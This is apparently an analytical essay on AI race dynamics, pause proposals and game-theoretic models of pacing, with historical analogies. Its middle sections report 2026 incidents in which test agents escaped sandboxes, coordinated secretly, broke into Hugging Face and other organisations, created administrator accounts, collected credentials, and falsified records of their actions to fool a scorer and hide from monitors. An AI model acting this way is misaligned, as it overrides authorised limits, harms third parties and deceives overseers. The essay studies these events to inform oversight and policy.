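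Trying to get ahead may also make the other side race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a game in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if the other side will certainly race when it sees a race, and will hold back with probability p when it sees restraint, then restraint has an expected payoff of 3p and racing a payoff of 1. Restraint is then better when p is above one third. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about p. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think mutual restraint is not hopeless, because China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

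### Does a pause make the next step larger?

One objection to slowing down is that computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime, so developers can train a much larger model than the last one when they start again. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls this stored capacity a "compute overhang" and gives it as a reason for starting early.

Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months, and a developer normally trains a new model at each doubling. After a two-year pause, the developer has 16 times as much. If it uses all of that to train its next model, one large step replaces four small ones.

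A developer that accumulated computers during a pause could still take small steps when it restarts. It could train models with 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times the original computing power, and study each before starting the next. It would already own the computers, so it could do this faster than if it had never paused. It could also use them to take a single large step, which is tempting because a rival that restarts on the same day might skip the smaller models.

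The stock might also be smaller than the objection assumes. Companies buy chips partly with money they expect from new models, and a long pause would reduce that income. If computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, it would grow 4-fold in two years rather than 16-fold. But researchers could keep using small models to find more efficient training methods, which would make the jump larger.

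A pause also gives people time to understand the systems they already have. The company in the earlier example needs six months to understand a model, and the best score rises by 7 points in that time. If it pauses for those six months and then uses all the stored progress at once, its next model will be 7 points beyond the last one it understood, the same distance as without a pause. A year's pause followed by a single jump would double that distance, while a pause followed by small steps would reduce it. The objection is therefore strongest against a long halt that ends with no limit on what developers do next. It is weaker against pacing as Amodei describes it, in which training continues but companies take long enough to align and safeguard each model.

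### Apollo's fewer, larger tests

The race to the Moon shows how competition can change the size of tests. Wernher von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the first stage of the three-stage Saturn V rocket with dummy stages on top, then replace each dummy with a live stage once the stages below it worked. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, decided instead on "all-up" testing, in which every stage would be live from the first flight. Testing one stage at a time would have used too many rockets and too much time to reach the Moon by the end of the decade.

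The first flight, in November 1967, went well. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two engines on the second stage shut down early, and the third stage's engine failed to restart. Engineers traced the engine failures to thin, broken fuel lines. In ground tests, air had frozen or condensed around the lines and damped their vibration, but this did not happen in a vacuum. The engineers redesigned the lines, found a way to reduce the shaking, and checked both repairs on the ground. The third flight, in December 1968, carried three astronauts around the Moon.

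NASA took larger steps to meet a deadline, and they worked. But it still took small steps on the ground, firing each stage repeatedly before flight. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages live, but Soviet engineers had no stand on which to fire the complete first stage. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed while that stage was running, and one destroyed the launch pad. The missing tests were only part of the cause, because the N1 also had less funding and a more complicated first stage than NASA's rocket.

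AI developers likewise run small experiments before a large training run. They can't test a neural network one stage at a time, though, because the behaviour they care about comes from the whole trained system. The broken fuel lines show that even a rocket can pass a test because the test differs from real use. Engineers could find that difference from the flight data and well-understood physics, and the rocket could not change its behaviour to pass a test, as an AI system might. If the third flight had failed, the loss of three lives might have ended the Apollo programme, but other people could still have built rockets.

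### Two nuclear calculations

Some American politicians and advisers want the country to develop AI the way it developed the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Such a programme could take very large steps. If it combined the computers of five equal companies, it could train a model with five times the computing power any of them could use alone, without buying more chips. It would also end the race among those companies, which should leave more resources for safety under Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. But if a rival country responded with its own programme, the race would continue between two secretive projects.

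The original Manhattan Project made very few full-scale attempts because bomb material was scarce. It tested the plutonium design once, in July 1945, and never tested the uranium bomb before dropping it on Hiroshima. A state AI project that put most of its computing power into one training run would have a similar reason to make few attempts.

The physicists did check for one final failure before the first atomic test. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. They checked this despite the race against Germany, but the work occupied only a few physicists and delayed nothing, so nobody knows whether the project would have waited if the answer had been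 unclear. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the test, they still wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 shows how such a calculation can go wrong. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers had assumed that the more common kind, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion it broke apart and produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later.

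Toby Ord compares the two calculations in *The Precipice* (2020). Physicists from the same tradition got one right and one wrong. He thinks that record is too poor to stake humanity's future on, though it does not mean the atmosphere had a 50% chance of burning. The Bravo designers had nine more years of experience and tests when they made their mistake.

Bravo's large step was the change from liquid to solid fuel. Judging the test by its expected yield would have missed this, because the designers expected a weaker explosion than the one of about 10 megatons that the United States had set off in 1952. AI developers can make the same mistake if they judge a step only by its gain on a capability index. A new model might score only 2 points more than the last one but reason in a way that the company's monitors cannot follow.

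Comparing AI to a bomb understates some of AI's risks and overstates others. A bomb explodes once and cannot copy itself or hide a fault from its designers, but most faults in an AI model do far less damage than a hydrogen bomb and are much easier to correct. The biggest difference is that AI researchers have no equation for how capable a model can become before it could take over. The Manhattan Project's physicists could name the reaction they feared and compare the energy it would gain with the energy it would lose.

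## What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers learned what their systems would do mostly by running them. OpenAI defended this as policy in March 2025. It first called for safety documentation as a condition of continuing training runs in September 2026, after its agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far of whether trial and error, already the company's usual method, corrects failures in time.

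### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

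Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

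METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the codes they needed. But the agents expected the automated scorer to reject codes obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their codes.

Some agents that read the message board recognised the attack as unethical and left. One hesitated because it had no permission to access Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whose instructions they followed.

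### Ten weeks of warnings

The incident met the first of the six conditions for learning from failure, because people survived it with their ability to respond intact. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. The second condition, that somebody notices, took much longer to meet:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
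|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload a shared service; OpenAI repairs it and clears the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
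| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company detected and analysed largely with AI of its own. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models three days later, 69 days after the first message, while investigating a separate alert about its research systems.

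Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the problem as a failure to see some warnings and to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't grasp the importance of the message board, though another team had seen an agent using it in May. The knowledge had not reached the people who needed it, as in 1974, when an American airline warned only its own pilots about a dangerous approach.

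OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running that software on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using a message board and decided that the test could continue.

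### Causes and corrections

OpenAI's early July fix lasted about a day. The company had treated the problem as a security fault in one service, so it closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests with the same kind of agents and the same impossible tasks.

In the second investigation, OpenAI examined records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and passed information to one another without permission. Training had reinforced the probing, so a better sandbox would have contained the behaviour without removing its cause.

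Outside investigators checked part of this account. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts. They took no fee but accepted computing credits and used an estimated $400,000 worth. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's handling of the case or its planned repairs. Their work is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did in July, but little evidence of whether the corrections were the right ones.

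OpenAI changed both the training and the surroundings:

- It now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- It is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
- It monitors the written reasoning in all training by reward and all testing where a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools.
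- For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Rewarding models for being honest when a task is broken weakens their incentive to cheat. But OpenAI can't yet know how well this training generalizes to tasks that are extremely hard but possible, where stopping early would also be a failure.

The company also found that its models were far less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. This is reassuring about the public product, but a developer has to remove such protections to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, so a safety test can be more dangerous than the release itself.

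People kept the power to stop the models, but the July incident tested it only mildly. Agents had gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers, and responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running. The attack on Hugging Face had faded well before any of this, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. At that point OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone, and METR could not establish why the runs ended.

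### September and after

OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its findings, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September a research model got out of its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

Much of the public detail comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If the alert was among the most severe, two hours is four times the limit OpenAI had set in August. A delay of that length can matter because in July more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first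 message.

Still, detection took minutes in September, compared with weeks in July, and the reported harm was far smaller. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no path to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

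This exercise is the safer form of trial and error, in which people provoke the failure themselves while watching for it. But it still found serious gaps after the company had already hardened its systems once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, uncovered several others, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

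Older failures also kept emerging. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical and took months to discover or disclose them. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June and the government learned of it in September. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made 27 such incidents public.

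The rising count is hard to interpret because OpenAI was searching its records much more thoroughly than before and would have found more incidents even if its agents had been behaving better. The 80 cases also include events far smaller than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report called that July attack an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. The 80 cases weaken that part of its account, because loss of control was evidently not rare, even if an attack on that scale may have been.

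Noticing failures also depends on staff who are willing to report them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside experts, and warn that former colleagues are now more reluctant to talk. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information, but that it agrees with their recommendations on outside evaluation. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But if the remaining staff believe the researchers, they may be slower to report the next problem, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

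### Similar failures at Anthropic

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that three of Anthropic's models had also entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

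These cases make it harder to blame the July attack on one company's carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, and both discovered afterward that a test of hacking skills had reached real targets. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by arguing that all large developers face such risks and that California had singled out one of them. If all large developers do face these risks, the industry has a common fault that no company found before its models had harmed somebody else.

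### What the companies stopped

Both companies interrupted some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward-based training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking evaluations run by outside parties, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
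| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

Fortune (2026) reported the summer pause at OpenAI and said that agents had hacked four unnamed services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic described its own measures in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

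The cancelled release is the best example in the record of an early correction. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a product it could have sold. Its other interruptions came after failures had already happened.

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and in August it had also written of great cost and delays to its research. The two pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days. At the industry's recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a complete halt of 25 days would lose about one point of progress. That is less than a third of the gain between any two successive Pro models that OpenAI released from October 2025 to April 2026. The full loss was probably larger, because the largest run waited longer and engineers were repairing sandboxes instead of improving products. A delay of a few weeks may hardly change how much the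 next model improves, but it can matter a great deal commercially when the lead changes hands about every seven weeks.

The interruptions did not noticeably slow the field. METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated over a period that included the company's pause. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop, which fixes were sufficient and when to resume.

### Evidence that rivals affected these choices

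Former staff say competition had weakened OpenAI's security for years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter. Some employees who raised concerns with the company's leaders came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

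These complaints are mostly about the theft of secrets rather than agents breaking out, but the same engineers and access controls deal with both problems. In August, according to one of the newspaper's sources, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. The company could presumably have moved some of them in May, when the first warnings appeared. The delay until after a public failure fits the view that competition had kept security a low priority. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people tend to neglect a danger until it has hurt them.

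Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company also added public roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change.

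This resembles *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading developer can take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead. Leads last a few weeks, so a rule that depends on a significant lead may seldom require a pause. Anthropic could answer that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones, and that the old pledge would have reduced its influence without making anyone safer. That may be correct, but it means that the position of rivals now helps determine whether the company goes ahead with a system it can't yet make safe.

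Anthropic acted more cautiously in the summer than its policy might suggest, since it suspended evaluations and some training without any rule obliging it to. But suspending certain training environments for a few weeks is much less than it had once pledged, which was to stop developing more capable models until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI's pauses were similarly limited. Companies in a race seem able to pause briefly to repair a fault they have seen. The record contains no case of a leading developer giving up its place in the race because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

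### Did the corrections come in time?

A supporter of trial and error can describe 2026 as a success because the failures were survivable. Hugging Face caught the July attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after tracing it, then let outsiders inspect the transcripts. OpenAI also changed how it trains its models and where it keeps them. After the attack it built a test that Sol often failed and Astra passed, and when another model escaped in September, the company knew within minutes. Without the July attack, OpenAI might have kept testing more capable models without monitoring their reasoning, and learned the same lesson later from a more harmful failure.

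The same events also support a much less reassuring reading, that OpenAI was lucky its agents were pursuing only a higher score. The victim noticed before OpenAI did, and OpenAI had missed or dismissed warnings for weeks. Agents rebuilt their message board a day after testing resumed. Another model escaped within a month after OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, and in October staff were still finding failures from the spring and summer.

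Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI got better at correcting failures while its models became more capable of causing them. If better safeguards halved the number of incidents but greater capability tripled the harm from each, expected harm would rise by half. Nobody has measured either effect. The fall from 700 agents in July to one research model in September is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

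The timing of repairs matters more than their number. OpenAI took almost ten weeks to understand a failure that agents began in May. The industry's top score on Epoch AI's index typically rises by nearly 3 points in that time. Such a delay was tolerable in 2026 because the agents could do only limited damage during it.

In his November lectures, Christiano treated the July attack as a preview of something worse. As Rob Wiblin summarises the argument, the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, in that the agents being tested ended up controlling the computers that ran the test. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

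Much of the danger in a takeover would come from those two elements, so the comparison is better evidence of what groups of agents can do than of their goals. METR's findings suggest that the agents were somewhat closer to the first element than Wiblin's summary implies. Many of them looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people rely on the same records, and an agent that saw its overseers as an obstacle could use the same technique to deceive them.

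There are weaker signs of the second element. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Theorists of AI risk expect a system with almost any large goal to collect general-purpose power, although the goal here was still to beat a test. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attack needed only 700 willing participants out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, which made it easier to organise than one that needed every agent to cooperate.

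Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that developers should probably slow down now. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee but was speaking for himself. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%, and he hopes precautions will make it much lower. He says any such number is a subjective judgement, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on.

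## What would make rivals slow down or show safety first

The pauses of 2026 were short, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. A company would lose less from a longer slowdown if its rivals slowed down too, either because it paid them to or because a rule required them to. In autumn 2026, economists modelled both possibilities, while companies and politicians proposed rules.

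### When two firms would slow down without a rule

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold AI to a safe pace. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than racing. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

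A firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's. Let a be the gain from the firm's own progress at full speed, and b the loss from its rival's, with a larger than b. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a − b. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises, each firm's profit grows at g(a − b) and neither faces any hazard.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ per year, and the firms discount future profits at r per year. If they start level with each other and with the threshold, their future profits are worth this many times their current annual profit:

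both race = 1 / (r + λ − (a − b))

both pace = 1 / (r − g(a − b))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(a − b) is no larger than r + λ − (a − b). The discount rate cancels, which leaves:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.10, that is 0.05, so the firms prefer to race unless the hazard is at least 5% a year. At 4% a year, they would race despite a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

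Even when both firms would prefer to pace, they may still race. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)a, because the rival goes on taking its profits. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, for any hazard up to (1 − g)a. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.20, that limit is 15% a year. With a discount rate of 20%, the three regions look like this:

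| Hazard per year above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which of the two is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 5% | 6.7 | 6.7 | Both |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Both |
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

Between 5% and 15%, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to leave. This range is (1 − g)b wide, so it is widest where competitors take the most business from each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. The firms could escape if each expected the other to pace as well. For instance, both could promise to pace until one breaks the agreement, and to race forever afterwards.

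In this model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, so a greater danger makes pacing more likely, whereas it made no difference in Tan's model. Faster safety research also helps, because firms give up less growth by pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two limits from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

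Firms can also start too late. Once above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, while the existing systems stay dangerous. At a hazard of 10% a year, two evenly matched firms in the example would both prefer pausing to racing only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years.

In the model, both firms know where the threshold is, which real developers don't, and safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms build. Supporters of iterative deployment would dispute the second assumption, because they think developers learn how to make AI safe largely by building it. If a pause also slowed safety research, it would achieve less than the model implies.

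### Progress that a rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but AI companies keep models to themselves for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a model and releasing it. A firm that breaks an agreement can then race in secret during the lag, and it keeps the lead it gains even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

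With the figures above, pacing can survive a lag of any length if the hazard is above 15% a year. At 10% it can survive a lag of about four years, at 6% only about eight months, and at 5% none. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the firms are only slightly better off pacing.

Companies could make pacing easier by letting outsiders follow their unreleased work, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR's embedded evaluators as an example. The evaluators wouldn't need the power to stop anything, because rivals could respond as soon as they learned of a breach. This part of Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a system becomes dangerous only on release, which is a weakness because the research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face was dangerous without being released.

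### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The monthly hazard is:

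hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is state risk, and the second is step risk. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both. Gan assumes S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64%.

Slowing down can raise the hazard as well as lower it. Suppose a stretch of progress takes one month at full speed and carries a state risk of 2% and a step risk of 2%. At half speed it takes two months, so the state risk doubles and the total rises from 4% to 6%. A slower laboratory benefits only if it reaches that stretch with enough extra knowledge to cut the hazard by a third, which takes nearly five months of research at Gan's rate. If people learned nothing from safety research, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

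Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss. Arriving earlier also improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least:

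3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

Here 0.0025 is the monthly discount rate, which is multiplied by three because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the damage. The rest reflects the incentive to win the prize. In that part, 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival, there are two rivals, and the prize makes up half of the industry's value. Under a common rule, delay does not change who wins and everyone's losses are included, so a month's delay is justified even if it lowers the total hazard by only 0.0025.

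The results, including the lengths that follow from Gan's formula, are:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One follows the common rule and two race | 35% for the two that race | 20 months for the two that race | 57% |
| All must spend 25% on safety, but may race | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
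| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All publish their capability findings at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan presents these numbers as part of an assumed scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set how strongly the prize attracts them to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real companies would race this fast.

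If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The rule also looks odd in practice, because companies would have to stop almost all capability research while their computing power kept doubling every six months, a nearly 2,900-fold increase over 69 months. They might not buy all those chips if they could hardly use them to build better models.

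### One careful company, open findings and a safety quota

According to Gan, if only one of the three laboratories holds back, risk falls by about 27% as much as it would under the common rule. The other two slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, since each could gain by breaking it.

The laboratories in Gan's model respond only to the prize and the danger, but real companies have other reasons to copy a careful rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that people who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices often tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, although being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that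 Anthropic draws others into the race to build AI as well as the race to the top, and considers even its best practices badly inadequate. Recruitment may spread a practice that is easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

Publishing everything ends the race in Gan's model because nobody can get ahead. A laboratory that does more research helps every laboratory reach superintelligence sooner, so it no longer keeps the benefit of speed for itself while sharing the danger with the others. But this requires every laboratory to publish every finding immediately, because a delay gives the discoverer a head start and private research restores the race. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. The model leaves out people who want to misuse the technology, and publication could help them.

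In Gan's model, a safety quota makes every laboratory devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. This reduces the danger, but the laboratories respond by racing harder and finish in 16 months instead of 18. Real companies would probably speed up less, because they can't take the extra computing power from customers at no cost, as the model's laboratories can. Combining the quota with a common speed limit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%, well below the level with the quota alone.

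### Proposals that demand evidence first

In September, OpenAI called for requiring evidence before a training run may continue, and it issued practical guidelines with that call. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should stop rewarding models for cheating, limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. A serious alert should also pause the run automatically. The guidelines don't cover internal use or release, which OpenAI handles through separate safety reviews.

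OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Other industries give this job to an outsider. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It is a crime to operate a platform there without a safety case that the regulator has accepted.

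On 30 November, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that would apply to the whole industry. It wants to base them mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time to help establish a shared measure.

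Perplexity is hard to improve by accident, but training by reward can teach a model new skills without lowering its perplexity. A developer could build a much more capable system this way without crossing a threshold. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which would have to catch such cases. The test for the first threshold is monitorability, and it might have delayed GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to monitor. OpenAI does not say who would enforce the thresholds or what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

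Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he asked for compulsory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November outline would also require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* adds that the government could block a model that failed independent safety tests.

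### Proposals that limit speed

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown, and signing did not commit their employers to anything.

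Amodei went further in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to accepting evaluators.

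His November outline would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help develop the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, except for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

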